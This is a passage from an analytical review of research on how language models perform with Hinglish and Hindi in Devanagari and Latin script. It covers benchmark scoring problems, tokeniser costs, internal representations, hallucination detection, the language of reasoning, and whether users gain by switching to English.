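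But a reply that counts as English may be the right response to the prompt. At the lightest level, the instructions were about three-quarters English on average, so a reply with the same mix would exceed the 70% limit. Many tasks also require only a number or a one-word label. The identifier, IndicLID, also introduces errors because it often misses romanised Hindi and does worst on short texts.

The rates near 100% are especially doubtful. In a later experiment, Das and colleagues trained two small Llama models to answer in romanised mixed language. Their measure classified 99.9% of the replies as English, which they attribute to the replies being written in Latin letters. If the main results contain the same error, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B doesn't show that the model ignored the user's language.

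### Marking errors and the Qwen3 exception

Two Qwen3 models scored higher on mixed instructions than on English ones. Qwen3-14B rose from 29.5% to 34.7% with the lightest mix, and Qwen3-4B from 32.3% to 34.4%. TamilLlama-7B also rose slightly, though the paper mentions only Qwen3 as an exception. Qwen3-14B is unlikely to understand mixed text better than English. Its English score is far below the 43.4% of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older model about a tenth of its size, so the English result probably reflects a failure to answer in the required format.

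In the four classification tasks, an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected label. A model that writes "positive" when the key has 1 is marked wrong, even if it understood the review. This could lower every score in the test, including those for English. Claude Opus 4.6 got only 68.7% in English on tasks as simple as school maths and sentiment, which suggests that some correct answers are being marked wrong.

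The labels are also inconsistent. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the printed prompt tells the model to answer 1 if it does and 0 if the first sentence leaves the matter open. The paper's description of the dataset reverses these numbers. In the sample item, the first sentence puts some pilots in General May's office, and the second says they had a good time there. The first sentence doesn't establish that, so a model that follows the prompt should answer 0, but the expected answer is 1. If the whole task has this problem, models lose marks for following the prompt.

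Other figures are certainly wrong, because Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B have identical results to the last decimal, both for accuracy and for English replies. At least two of the three sets must be copies. Das and colleagues report that training on similar material raised two small Llama models to about 86%. But both models scored 100% on breaking questions into steps. Since the steps can be worded in many ways, this suggests that the test items closely resembled the training items.

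These problems make the exact size of the gap unreliable. Its direction is more credible, because all three closed models and most of the open ones lost accuracy, and other studies found gaps in the same direction. For example, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave false answers more often in Hindi and Hinglish than in English on the same facts (Singh, 2026, *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*).

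### How both results can be right

In both of the main studies, scores were lower on mixed text than on English, by up to about 5 points for the larger models in the first and by 7.5 points for Claude in the second. The first study looks more favourable because it also compares mixed text with native-script text, which Das and colleagues did not do. If scores on mixed text fall between those on English and native-script text, then mixing in English words raises scores on a Hindi question, and mixing in Hindi words lowers them on an English one.

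*Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on language mixing in both directions. One set of tests put English nouns into Arabic, German, French and Chinese text, and the other put nouns from those languages into English text. The results therefore don't directly cover Hindi. The questions tested reading comprehension, general knowledge and whether one sentence follows from another. The results for Arabic were as follows:

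| Model | Arabic | Arabic with English nouns | English with Arabic nouns | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 66% | 66% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% | 66% | 65% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 52% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 44% | 48% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 48% | 47% | 57% |

All eight models tested follow this pattern. Mixing appears to improve the answers if one looks only at the first two columns of scores, and to make them worse if one looks only at the last two.

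The pattern does not hold when a model is almost as good in the other language as in English. Qwen2.5-72B scored 69% in English and 68% in French, but 65% in English with French nouns. French with English nouns did no better than plain French. So mixing can itself lower scores slightly, and English words more than make up for this only when the model is weak in the other language.

The strongest chatbots now score within a point or two as well on exams in Devanagari Hindi as on the same exams in English, so they have little to gain from English words in a Hindi question. Hinglish could even be the form they handle worst. Neither of the main studies can settle this, because the first tested only small models and the second had no Hindi version for comparison.

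Whether the languages are mixed grammatically seems to have little effect on accuracy. When Mohamed and colleagues replaced about 20% of the English words at random instead of choosing nouns that fitted the sentence, scores fell by similar amounts. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell slightly less with random replacement, to 68% with Arabic words. However, random replacement may also have changed fewer of the important words, so grammar may still affect accuracy.

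On English text containing Arabic nouns, telling the model to expect mixed text raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 65% to 70% but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 66% to 53%. A prompt that improves one chatbot's answers to Hinglish may therefore worsen another's.

The first of the two main studies uses factual questions made from templates, and the second uses altered exam items and product reviews. Neither uses everyday messages, so their scores don't measure whether someone asking about a loan, for example, would get advice in words they can follow.

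### Programming problems in Hinglish

*HinglishEval*, by Pawagi, Gupta and colleagues, tested models on the same programming tasks in English and romanised Hinglish. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. GPT-4 drafted the Hinglish instructions, and seven students who were native Hindi speakers checked the translations and corrected 74 of them. A model's code counted as correct only if it passed a set of tests.

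| Model | English | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.0% | 65.9% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 73.8% | 59.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.6% | 58.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 39.6% | 28.7% |

Most of the capable models did worse in Hinglish, but GPT-4 solved 12 more problems in Hinglish than in English. It may have had an advantage because it wrote the first draft of the Hinglish instructions, so many of them were in its own wording. Pawagi and colleagues also ran each model only once per problem, and a small change in wording can alter the code a model writes. They used a second method that adjusts for the difficulty of each problem, and it rated GPT-4 about the same in both languages. But this method isn't a reliable check, because it rated Phi-3 much higher in Hinglish even though Phi-3 solved 23 fewer problems in Hinglish than in English.

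The instructions are much closer to what the Indian programming students wrote than the lightest items in Indi-RomCoM are. One reads "Diye gaye positive integer n ke odd digits ka product return karo", which asks for the product of the odd digits of a positive whole number. The grammar is Hindi and nearly all the content words are English. Its CMI by the usual formula is about 45, close to the maximum of 50. Unlike a loan request, the prompts also gave models the name of the function and often some sample results, neither of which changed in translation.

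Many models wrote faulty code from Hinglish instructions for problems they had solved correctly in English. For example, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked in Hinglish to split a string at commas or spaces, it wrote code that split the string only where a comma and a space came together. The study's results show that Hinglish once made models much worse at programming, but all the models it tested are now old, so it doesn't show whether this is still true.

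### Hinglish scores for stronger models

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, tested 11 models on harder factual questions. They used GPT-5.2 to mix English with 12 other languages, including Hindi, and made both Devanagari and romanised versions of the Hinglish. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | English | Hinglish, Devanagari version | Hinglish, romanised |
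|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.3 | 23.4 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 23.7 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5 | 17.8 | 18.6 |

GPT-4.1 kept 93% of its English score in Hinglish, whether the text was in Devanagari or Latin letters. GPT-OSS 120B lost more and did slightly worse with romanised text, while Llama did slightly better with it. Winata and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either script across the four Indian languages they tested. When a question contains English words, writing it in Latin letters seems to make little difference for most models. The study didn't test plain Hindi, so it can't show whether the English words helped.

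Averaged over all the languages, mixing lowered scores by about 11% of their English value. But Winata and colleagues report that models did better with denser mixing, which seems to contradict Das and colleagues' results. The two studies define density differently. Winata and colleagues' version of the CMI also counts switches between languages, so the loan request has a CMI of 37.5 instead of 12.5.

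Density also varied with grammar. The versions that kept English grammar scored best on average, and in most languages they were also among the most densely mixed. In Hindi, however, they were the least dense, with an index of 35, compared with 54 for the versions that kept Hindi grammar. English grammar may therefore explain the higher scores better than density does. Native speakers rated romanised Hinglish less natural with English grammar (3.9 out of 5) than with Hindi grammar (4.5), so people would be less likely to type the form that models handle best.

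OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes a test in 12 languages, counting Hinglish as one of them. Indian experts wrote the questions and set the criteria for marking each answer. Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, reports that GPT-5 scored highest in Hindi (about 45%) and Hinglish (44%). GPT-5 scored 34.9% overall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.3%.

The one-point difference suggests that Hinglish caused GPT-5 no special trouble, but the Hinglish questions may have been easier, since they are not translations of the Hindi ones. There is also no score for the same questions in English. The newest models from leading laboratories in these studies are Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, which scored nearly as well in Devanagari Hindi as in English on exam questions.

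## Why models handle some languages and scripts worse

In the tests so far, small models lose far more accuracy in Hindi than large ones, and models often do worse in Telugu and Yoruba than in Hindi. Researchers trace these gaps to the text a model learns from, how its tokeniser splits that text, how the model represents languages internally, and the language it reasons in. These causes are hard to separate because a language with little text on the web is usually tokenised poorly too.

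### How little Hindi there is to learn from

Hindi has more than 500 million speakers, but less than 0.1% of websites use it, according to W3Techs' *Usage of Hindi as content language broken down by CSS frameworks* (2026). This is only a rough guide to how much Hindi text is online, because a newspaper with a million pages and a shop with one page each count as one site.

A model can partly make up for this by applying what it learns in one language to another. *Beyond Bilingual* cites an experiment in which adding text from other languages helped models of low-resource languages about as much as adding up to a third more text in the low-resource language itself. The benefit was larger when the added languages had similar grammar. Adding text from other languages made models worse at high-resource languages.

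Romanised Hindi is scarcer still in training data. Benton and colleagues report that large multilingual web collections mostly leave out romanised South Asian text. mC4, one of the best-known collections, has romanised text in six languages. Hindi is the only South Asian one, and reviewers judged the romanised sets to be of poor quality. Part of the reason is probably that the people who build these collections sort web pages with language identifiers, many of which have had no label for romanised Hindi. Much romanised Hindi is also in private messages, which developers can't freely collect.

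Some developers generate the missing text. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) translated English documents into 12 Indian languages in native script, then used Google's Gemma 4 31B to convert some of the translations to Latin letters. An earlier attempt to translate English directly into romanised text produced more invented material and more leftover English. The romanised documents give a model practice with Latin spellings but no new facts, since each repeats a native-script document. They are also translations, so they are unlikely to resemble a hurried message about a loan.

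### How a tokeniser cuts text

A tokeniser learns its units from a sample of text before the model's main training begins. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It repeatedly joins the two units that most often appear side by side into a new unit, until it reaches a set number of units. OpenAI's o200k_base, the tokeniser of GPT-4o and GPT-5, has about 200,000 units. A common string, such as *loan* with the space before it, becomes a single token, while a rare string remains split into several.

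Devanagari is at a disadvantage because it takes more bytes to encode than the Latin alphabet. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Devanagari character. A vowel sign attached to a consonant is a separate character, so the word मुझे ("to me") has four characters and takes 12 bytes, compared with five bytes for *mujhe*. The whole loan request takes 98 bytes in Devanagari, 38 in English, 39 in romanised Hindi and 40 in Hinglish.

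The tokeniser therefore needs two merges to assemble one Hindi character. If the sample contains plenty of Hindi, further merges produce whole words and the extra bytes hardly matter. Otherwise, Hindi words stay in fragments, and a token can end partway through a character.

The usual measure of this fragmentation is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Indian company Gnani.AI adapted an Nvidia model whose tokeniser used 2.05 tokens per Hindi word and 4.97 per Malayalam word. The company added 32,000 tokens learned from eight Indian languages, which reduced fertility to 1.66 for Hindi and 2.77 for Malayalam, and lowered the average for the eight languages by 39%.

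Fertility can mislead when two languages use different numbers of words for the same content. Sanskrit is an extreme case because it fuses several words into one. *Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens* (2026) compared Sanskrit with English on several tokenisers. Judging by fertility, Sanskrit needed 2.3 to 8.4 times as many tokens as English, but for the same content it needed 1.8 to 7.9 times as many. The loan request has eight words in Hindi and ten in English, so fertility would also slightly overstate how many more tokens the Hindi version needs. Comparing total tokens for the same content avoids the problem.

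### Tokens for the four forms

Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) made this comparison for nine public tokenisers in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*. They used 2,009 professionally translated sentences for Hindi and 13,732 social media posts with English translations for Hinglish. They also compared Devanagari with romanised Hindi on 10,000 Wikipedia extracts that native speakers had romanised. The table gives tokens per English token. The romanised column is their Hindi ratio multiplied by their ratio of romanised to Devanagari tokens, so it is rougher than the others.

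| Tokeniser | Hindi in Devanagari | Romanised Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.78 | 1.91 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.43 | 1.90 | 1.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.81 | 1.91 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 1.57 | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| Sarvam-30B | 1.31 | 1.61 | 1.20 |
| Sarvam-1 | 1.14 | 2.01 | 1.49 |

Newer tokenisers split Devanagari into far fewer tokens but have hardly changed the count for romanised Hindi. With GPT-4's tokeniser, Hindi typed in Latin letters took 60% fewer tokens than Hindi in Devanagari. With GPT-4o's it takes 8% more, and with Sarvam-1's 76% more. Raj and colleagues similarly found that romanised Hindi took 66% more tokens than Devanagari, and that romanised Tamil took more than two and a half times as many as Tamil script. But they romanised the text by machine, using ITRANS, a formal scheme that few people use in messages.

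Hinglish needs fewer tokens than romanised Hindi because its English words are often single tokens. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the Hinglish posts still used 1.28 times as many tokens as their translations. Part of this difference has nothing to do with the tokeniser, since the posts had 8% more words. The rest comes from their using 18% more tokens per word.

These averages show roughly how much the loan request would cost and how much of the context window it would use. The English version should take 11 tokens with o200k_base, one for each of its ten common words and one for the question mark. The other rows are estimates from the ratios, since an exact count would require running the tokeniser on each sentence. The prices use GPT-5's input rate of $1.25 per million tokens and the exchange rate of 5 November 2026. The last column concerns the context window, which is the maximum number of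 tokens a model can take in at once.

| Form | Estimated tokens | Price of a million such requests | Content that fits in the context window (English = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11 | ₹1,300 | 100 |
| Hindi in Devanagari | 17 | ₹2,000 | 64 |
| Romanised Hindi | 19 | ₹2,200 | 59 |
| Hinglish | 14 | ₹1,700 | 78 |

The estimate for Devanagari is probably too high. GPT-4's tokeniser averages about one token per Devanagari character, which would give about 38 tokens for this request. That is 3.5 times the English count instead of 4.78, because the English request consists of very short words that each still take a whole token. GPT-4o's tokeniser needs about a third as many tokens as GPT-4's for Hindi, so the request would take 12 or 13. Arimbur and colleagues note that short everyday sentences can appear to need almost no extra tokens, while longer ones still need many more than English.

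Answers usually cost more than questions, because they are longer and GPT-5's output tokens are eight times the price of its input tokens. Arimbur and colleagues worked out the monthly bill for an imaginary customer support chatbot that handles 100,000 chats, each of which would take 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English. They assumed that the chatbot replies in the customer's language.

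| Language | GPT-4o | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|
| English | ₹56,600 | ₹3,600 |
| Hinglish | ₹72,600 | ₹4,300 |
| Hindi | ₹89,100 | ₹4,700 |
| Odia | ₹283,600 | ₹5,100 |

The cost depends far more on the model than on the language. A developer would pay less to run the service in Odia on Sarvam's model than in English on GPT-4o, though this ignores any difference in answer quality.

Researchers have known about these differences since at least 2023, when Petrov and colleagues showed that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, and Ahia and colleagues showed that speakers of many languages paid more for worse results. Progress since then has been uneven. From GPT-4's tokeniser to GPT-4o's, the token count for Odia fell from 12.5 times the English count to 5.0 times, while the count for Santali, in its own Ol Chiki script, rose from 12.8 times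 to 13.7. Sarvam-30B uses only 1.8 times as many tokens for Santali as for English, so the script itself doesn't require such high counts.

### Whether extra tokens cause wrong answers

A language could be harder for a model to learn if the tokeniser cuts its words in the wrong places. The Hindi verb *karna* ("to do") consists of the stem *kar* and the ending *na*, and a model that always saw those two pieces could recognise the stem in other forms of the verb. Arimbur and colleagues measured what share of tokenisers' splits inside Hindi words fall at such boundaries. The share was 20% for GPT-4o's tokeniser and 34% for Sarvam-30B's. Cutting after every character, which ignores grammar, would score 14%, only a little below GPT-4o's tokeniser.

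In the IndicKLAR tests, small models also did worse in languages that took more tokens. But larger models' scores on MMLU-ProX, the harder translated exam, don't follow token counts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 11 points lower in Bengali than in Hindi, although its tokeniser, the same as DeepSeek-V3's, uses fewer tokens for Bengali (2.0 times the English count, compared with 2.8 for Hindi). With reasoning, the largest Qwen3 model came within 3 points of its English score in Telugu, although its tokeniser is almost the same as Qwen2.5's, which needs seven times as many tokens for Telugu as for English. Needing more tokens for a language makes a strong model slower and more expensive to use, but evidently doesn't have to make it much less accurate.

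Shani and colleagues reviewed research on whether some languages are inherently harder for models to learn and conclude that they mostly are not. Gaps between languages often shrink when researchers equalise how finely the tokeniser cuts each language and how much content the model sees. A gigabyte of Hindi in Devanagari, at three bytes per character, holds far less content than a gigabyte of English, so a model trained on one gigabyte of each learns from less Hindi. Languages with many word endings once seemed especially hard to model, but researchers later found a much weaker effect after correcting for such differences.

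This evidence points to the tokeniser and the training data rather than Hindi grammar, but it doesn't show which of the two matters more. Researchers can equalise exposure in an experiment by holding back English text, but a company training a chatbot has no reason to do that, and it can't obtain as much Hindi as English. Much of the research in the review also measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and Shani and colleagues warn that a model can do this well and still be unreliable at actual tasks. They also suggest a third cause, which is that languages compete for a model's limited capacity. This hurts performance most when the languages are very different.

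These causes are hard to separate in practice. Gnani.AI's model scored 5.2 points higher than the Nvidia model on a set of Indian-language tests and 1.7 points lower in English. But Raj and colleagues had changed the tokeniser, the training text and the later instruction training, and any of these changes could have produced the gain.

### English in the middle layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which revises the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The model normally turns these numbers into a word only after the last layer, but researchers can apply that step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce at that point.

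Wendler and colleagues examined the layers of Meta's Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text, in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). When the model translated the French *fleur* into Chinese, for example, the English word *flower* was more likely than the Chinese character in the middle layers, and the Chinese character became more likely only near the end. The researchers suggested that the middle layers represent concepts in a way that is closer to English than to other languages. This is a weaker claim than saying the model translates everything into English.

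If a model stored facts independently of language, it would recall them equally well in every language. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, cite several studies from 2025 that found language-independent representations in larger models, and two that found representations tied to a script. They tested whether facts carry over from one language to another, using questions about local matters that a model had probably read about in only one or a few languages. One was an English question about a Serbian monastery.

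One study tested five open reasoning models, adjusting statistically for each model's general ability and its reading comprehension in the language of the question. Accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the question was in the same script as the language the fact came from. After accounting for script, the study found no significant difference based on whether the two languages were related, or even the same.

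Names are one obstacle. When the researchers started the model's reasoning with the key name in its original language and script, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on the others. This agrees with the IndicKLAR results, in which English names helped far more than other English words. But supplying the name closes only a small part of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may come from the questions, because a rare name can have several plausible spellings in another script and a translator has to pick one.

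A model may therefore have more trouble recalling a fact that appears online mainly in English when the question is in Devanagari, and likewise a fact recorded mainly in Hindi when the question is in English. The study had no romanised questions, but romanised Hindi uses the same letters as English, so it might make facts from English sources easier to recall and facts from Hindi sources harder.

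### Where Hinglish sits between the two languages

*Neither Here Nor There* (Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines how models represent Hinglish. It uses encoders, which are small models that turn a sentence into numbers without writing a reply. Sentences with the same meaning should get similar numbers in any language.

The researchers assembled about 21,000 sentences in English, Devanagari Hindi and romanised Hinglish. They tested an encoder called XLM-R and two versions of it with extra training on Hinglish, one in Latin letters only and the other in both scripts. For each sentence, the encoder had to pick the version in another language from 11 candidates, so guessing would be right about 9% of the time. The table shows results from each encoder's last layer, averaged over both matching directions.

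| Encoder | English–Hindi | English–Hinglish | Hindi–Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 56.6% | 50.6% | 39.4% |
| With extra training in Latin letters | 21.3% | 68.5% | 20.3% |
| With extra training in both scripts | 84.1% | 89.7% | 75.3% |

Without extra training, the encoder matched English with Hindi best and Hindi with Hinglish worst, although most Hinglish sentences contain a good deal of Hindi. Training only on text in Latin letters brought Hinglish closer to English and pushed Devanagari Hindi away from both. Mazumder and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to Hinglish damages its link between English and Hindi. Training XLM-R in both scripts avoided this damage and improved matching for all three pairs, but in a second family of encoders it still slightly weakened the link between English and Hindi. The differences are much smaller when averaged over all layers, so the last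 layer exaggerates them.

The Hindi sentences may make Hindi look closer to English than it is. Two of the three source collections had no Hindi, so the researchers produced it with Google Translate, apparently from the English. Hindi translated from English would match the English better than it matches the original Hinglish post.

The encoders also relied more on the English words in a Hinglish sentence than on the Hindi words. The researchers infer that models understand Hinglish mainly through English. But in Hinglish, English tends to supply the nouns, while Hindi supplies grammatical words such as *ke* and *liye*. Nouns carry more of the meaning in any language, so a fairer test would compare English nouns with Hindi nouns. It is also unclear how far this applies to chatbots, which are far larger and are trained to generate text.

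### Hallucination in Hindi and Hinglish

Singh tested whether a model's false answers can be detected from its internal numbers. Three open models each answered 5,674 questions about short passages supplied with them: 2,242 in Hindi, 1,190 in English and 2,242 in Hinglish. Singh made the Hinglish items by replacing about 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words in the Hindi items with English words from a dictionary. Singh counted an answer as faithful if its words overlapped enough with the reference answer, and otherwise as a hallucination.

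| Model | Faithful in English | Faithful in Hindi | Faithful in Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.9% | under 1% | under 1% |

The three models did about as badly in Hinglish as in Hindi, so mixing the languages had little additional effect. But the Hindi scores are suspiciously low for questions whose answers are in the passage. A correct answer in English would count as a hallucination because it shares no words with the Hindi reference answer, and so would a correct answer worded differently. The Hindi and English questions also don't all test the same facts, because nearly half the Hindi questions have no English counterpart. The models are probably less reliable in Hindi, but the table can't show by how much.

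Singh then trained simple classifiers to tell faithful answers from hallucinated ones, using only the numbers inside the model. The classifiers were scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen faithful answer as more likely to be faithful than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

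Classifiers trained only on English or only on Hindi scored between 0.88 and 0.99 on Hinglish. For every model, the Hindi-trained ones scored higher than the English-trained ones, whether they used the numbers from just before the answer or from its end.

| Training language | AUROC on Hinglish, before the answer | AUROC on Hinglish, after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.88–0.92 | 0.92–0.94 |
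| Hindi | 0.94–0.95 | 0.96–0.99 |

Singh suggests that training on Hindi works better because the Hinglish items keep Hindi grammar and most of the Hindi words. A simpler explanation is that Singh made each Hinglish item from a Hindi one, so the classifiers trained on Hindi had already seen the test passages and questions with fewer English words in them.

The high scores may not reflect truthfulness either. When Singh trained and tested classifiers in the same language, they scored 0.95 to 0.99 in Hindi but only 0.76 to 0.89 in English. It would be odd if models represented truth more clearly in the language they handle worse. If many of the "hallucinations" in Hindi were answers in the wrong language or format, a classifier could score highly by detecting the language or format. Mistral also gave only 17 faithful answers in Hindi, too few for a reliable result. The study gives some reason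 to hope that a hallucination detector built for Hindi would work on Hinglish, but Singh recommends checking this on Hinglish that people actually wrote.

### The language of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may not be in the user's language. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that two of the larger open models they studied reasoned in a different language from their answer more than 90% of the time. The models usually reasoned in English and replied in the language of the question.

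To test whether this helps, the researchers supplied the first words of the reasoning, such as "Okay" for English or "Primero" for Spanish, and the models generally continued in that language. The table shows average scores for four models on 32 subjects from the translated MMLU exam. The models averaged 83.0% on the original English questions.

| Language of the question | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the question's language |
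|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 83.8% | 78.7% |
| Chinese | 83.1% | 80.2% |
| Japanese | 80.8% | 74.0% |
| Korean | 77.6% | 71.2% |
| Swahili | 48.8% | 35.3% |

Models did better in every language when they reasoned in English. In Spanish this closed the gap entirely, so the models understood the questions well enough and had trouble only with reasoning in Spanish. In Swahili it closed less than a third of the nearly 48-point gap, and most of the remaining loss probably came from failing to understand the questions.

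Tam and colleagues did not test models that were forced to reason in Hindi. The nearest language they tested was Telugu. The models solved 70.0% of a set of maths problems when they reasoned in English and 46.2% when they reasoned in Telugu. The performance of smaller models generally dropped more when they reasoned in the user's language. For questions about local customs, reasoning in the local language made little difference in most regions.

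The comparison is between models forced to reason in one language and models forced to reason in another, so it doesn't mean that a user could gain 13 points in Swahili by telling a chatbot to think in English. The models mostly reasoned in English already. The experiment by Bandarkar and colleagues suggests the same about somewhat newer models. All five almost always reasoned in English, although the Qwen3 and GLM models sometimes used Chinese for Chinese questions. As a control, the researchers gave three of the models an English opening without the helpful name, and no model's average score changed by more than 0.6 points. They did not force the models to reason in other languages, so it isn't known whether doing so still does as much harm.

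Reasoning in English may help explain why extra reasoning narrowed Qwen3's gap in Hindi on MMLU-ProX. It can also lead a model to reply in English. Raj and colleagues gave Gnani.AI's model further training that rewarded correct answers, in any language, on tasks such as mathematics. The model improved at mathematics and science, but on questions that asked it to find an answer in an Indian-language passage, the share of its answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

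The model could apparently still read these languages. Accuracy roughly doubled among the answers it still gave in the right script, although those may have been answers to easier questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a reward for replying in the right language, and the model went back to doing so.

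## What changes when the user switches to English

If chatbots often reason in English, writing to them in English may get better answers. *Better To Ask in English?* (Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it usually does, even for questions about India. Many of the professional writers in the Toloka survey believed the same.

### What the argument assumes

How much a bilingual user could gain by switching from Hindi to English depends on the model. The argument for switching is that models score higher in English on the same questions. Some small models do far worse on exam questions in Hindi, but the strongest chatbots do almost equally well in both languages, so their users could gain little on such questions by switching.

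Even if a model scores much higher in English than in Hindi on a parallel benchmark, switching to English may not help a user. The benchmark's English questions are usually the originals, written by someone with good English, while a person who thinks of a question in Hindi has to produce the English version themselves. Switching helps only if they can express the whole request in English, the question loses nothing in translation, and they can read and check the answer.

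### How good the user's English has to be

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied what happens when the English is poor in *Lost in Translation*. They built FABLE, a set of 190,911 English versions of real chatbot requests that people had typed in Chinese. The requests were for writing tasks, such as drafting an email or a story. A language model, Qwen3-32B, translated them into English of varying quality, following a rubric for marking learners' essays. The rubric has five scales, each from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent): content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (mainly grammar) and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation).

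At the lowest level, a request for help with an email begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", which is ungrammatical but clear.

The researchers gave 5,000 of these requests to 34 open models, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 5. The rating model received a fluent translation of each request instead of the version given to the tested models, so it judged each answer against what the person had meant, as that person would.

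An improvement of one level on any of four scales went with a rating 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Content and mechanics mattered more than vocabulary and grammar. (The researchers left organisation out of this calculation because it overlapped too much with the other scales.)

A change of 0.14 on a five-point scale is small, but people who write poor English tend to score low on several of the four English scales at once. If the effects add up, dropping one level on all four would lower the rating by 0.26 to 0.46 points, and dropping from excellent to very poor would lower it by roughly 0.8 to 1.4. Even the one-level drop is larger than the 0.21-point rise that went with a tenfold increase in model size. However, that small rise could also mean that the rater was bad at telling strong models from weak ones. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with those of two human judges on a sample of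 100 answers.

The models hardly ever copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers. But in a separate test of three models, requests with thin content, weak organisation or limited vocabulary got answers with similar weaknesses. Someone with poor English who asks for help with a formal letter may therefore get one that is correctly spelled but rather thin.

Some of the effect may have little to do with English. For the lowest level of content, the researchers told the translating model to make the ideas "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". A vague request would get a worse answer in any language. However, human judges rated 100 translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, and the score varied little with the intended level of content.

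Grammar may matter very little. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and spelling were still associated with better answers, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse ones. Shaky grammar may therefore barely affect the answers a Hindi speaker gets in English, as long as the request includes every relevant detail.

The mistakes in FABLE also come from a model imitating poor English, based on Chinese requests, and Hindi speakers may make different ones. The researchers tested only models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and looked only at the first reply, which a person can often repair with a follow-up. They did not test the original Chinese requests, so the results show that better English gets better answers, but not whether the same people would have done better in Chinese.

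For *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024), 124 native and non-native speakers of English wrote more than 12,000 prompts for a fixed set of tasks. On tasks with one correct answer, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. The difference was about one percentage point or less for the other four models.

Non-native speakers got better results on one task, in which models had to work out what rating a food review was meant to express. GPT-4o was right for 84% of reviews by non-native speakers but only 77% of those by native speakers, which it tended to read as more favourable than they were. Non-native speakers also came out slightly ahead on writing tasks, but this is weak evidence of better answers. The researchers scored each answer by its similarity to what the same model wrote from the original prompt, and non-native speakers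 had kept closer to the original wording when paraphrasing.

Most of these participants rated their English at C1 or C2, the top two levels of the European scale, and Reusens and colleagues discarded prompts from people who had misunderstood the task. The study therefore shows that fluent second-language speakers lost very little with the models of 2024. It doesn't contradict the larger losses in FABLE, which covers much weaker English.

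The study also found that Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when the researchers told it that the user was a non-native speaker, partly because it answered some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian. Accuracy fell just as far when they wrongly described native speakers as non-native, so the description caused the drop, not the prompts. With that model, apologising for one's English might have reduced accuracy more than the English itself did, though newer models may not react this way.

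### Questions that lose something in English

Some questions are harder for chatbots to answer in English, however well the user writes. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions, written in 14 languages. To answer one Chinese example, a model has to work out which festival falls in late August and what different flowers mean in Chinese culture. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.48% of the original questions correctly, but 36.40% of the English translations.

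Models scored 8 points lower in English, even though the way Lin and colleagues chose the questions should, if anything, have helped English. They tried to make a question harder if models could already answer it in its original form, and dropped any that every model setup got right. This lowers scores on the originals, and a model that failed a question partly by bad luck might get it right on a new attempt in English.

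The researchers favour lost cultural meaning as the explanation, but there are at least two others. Gemini could search the web, and it may have found more useful pages when it searched in the local language. The researchers also deliberately left the country's name out of the questions, so the model had to infer it from clues such as idioms and institutions. Translation removes a strong clue, the original language, but a real user can make up for that by naming the place. The comparison also used only one model, and the languages included Bengali but not Hindi.

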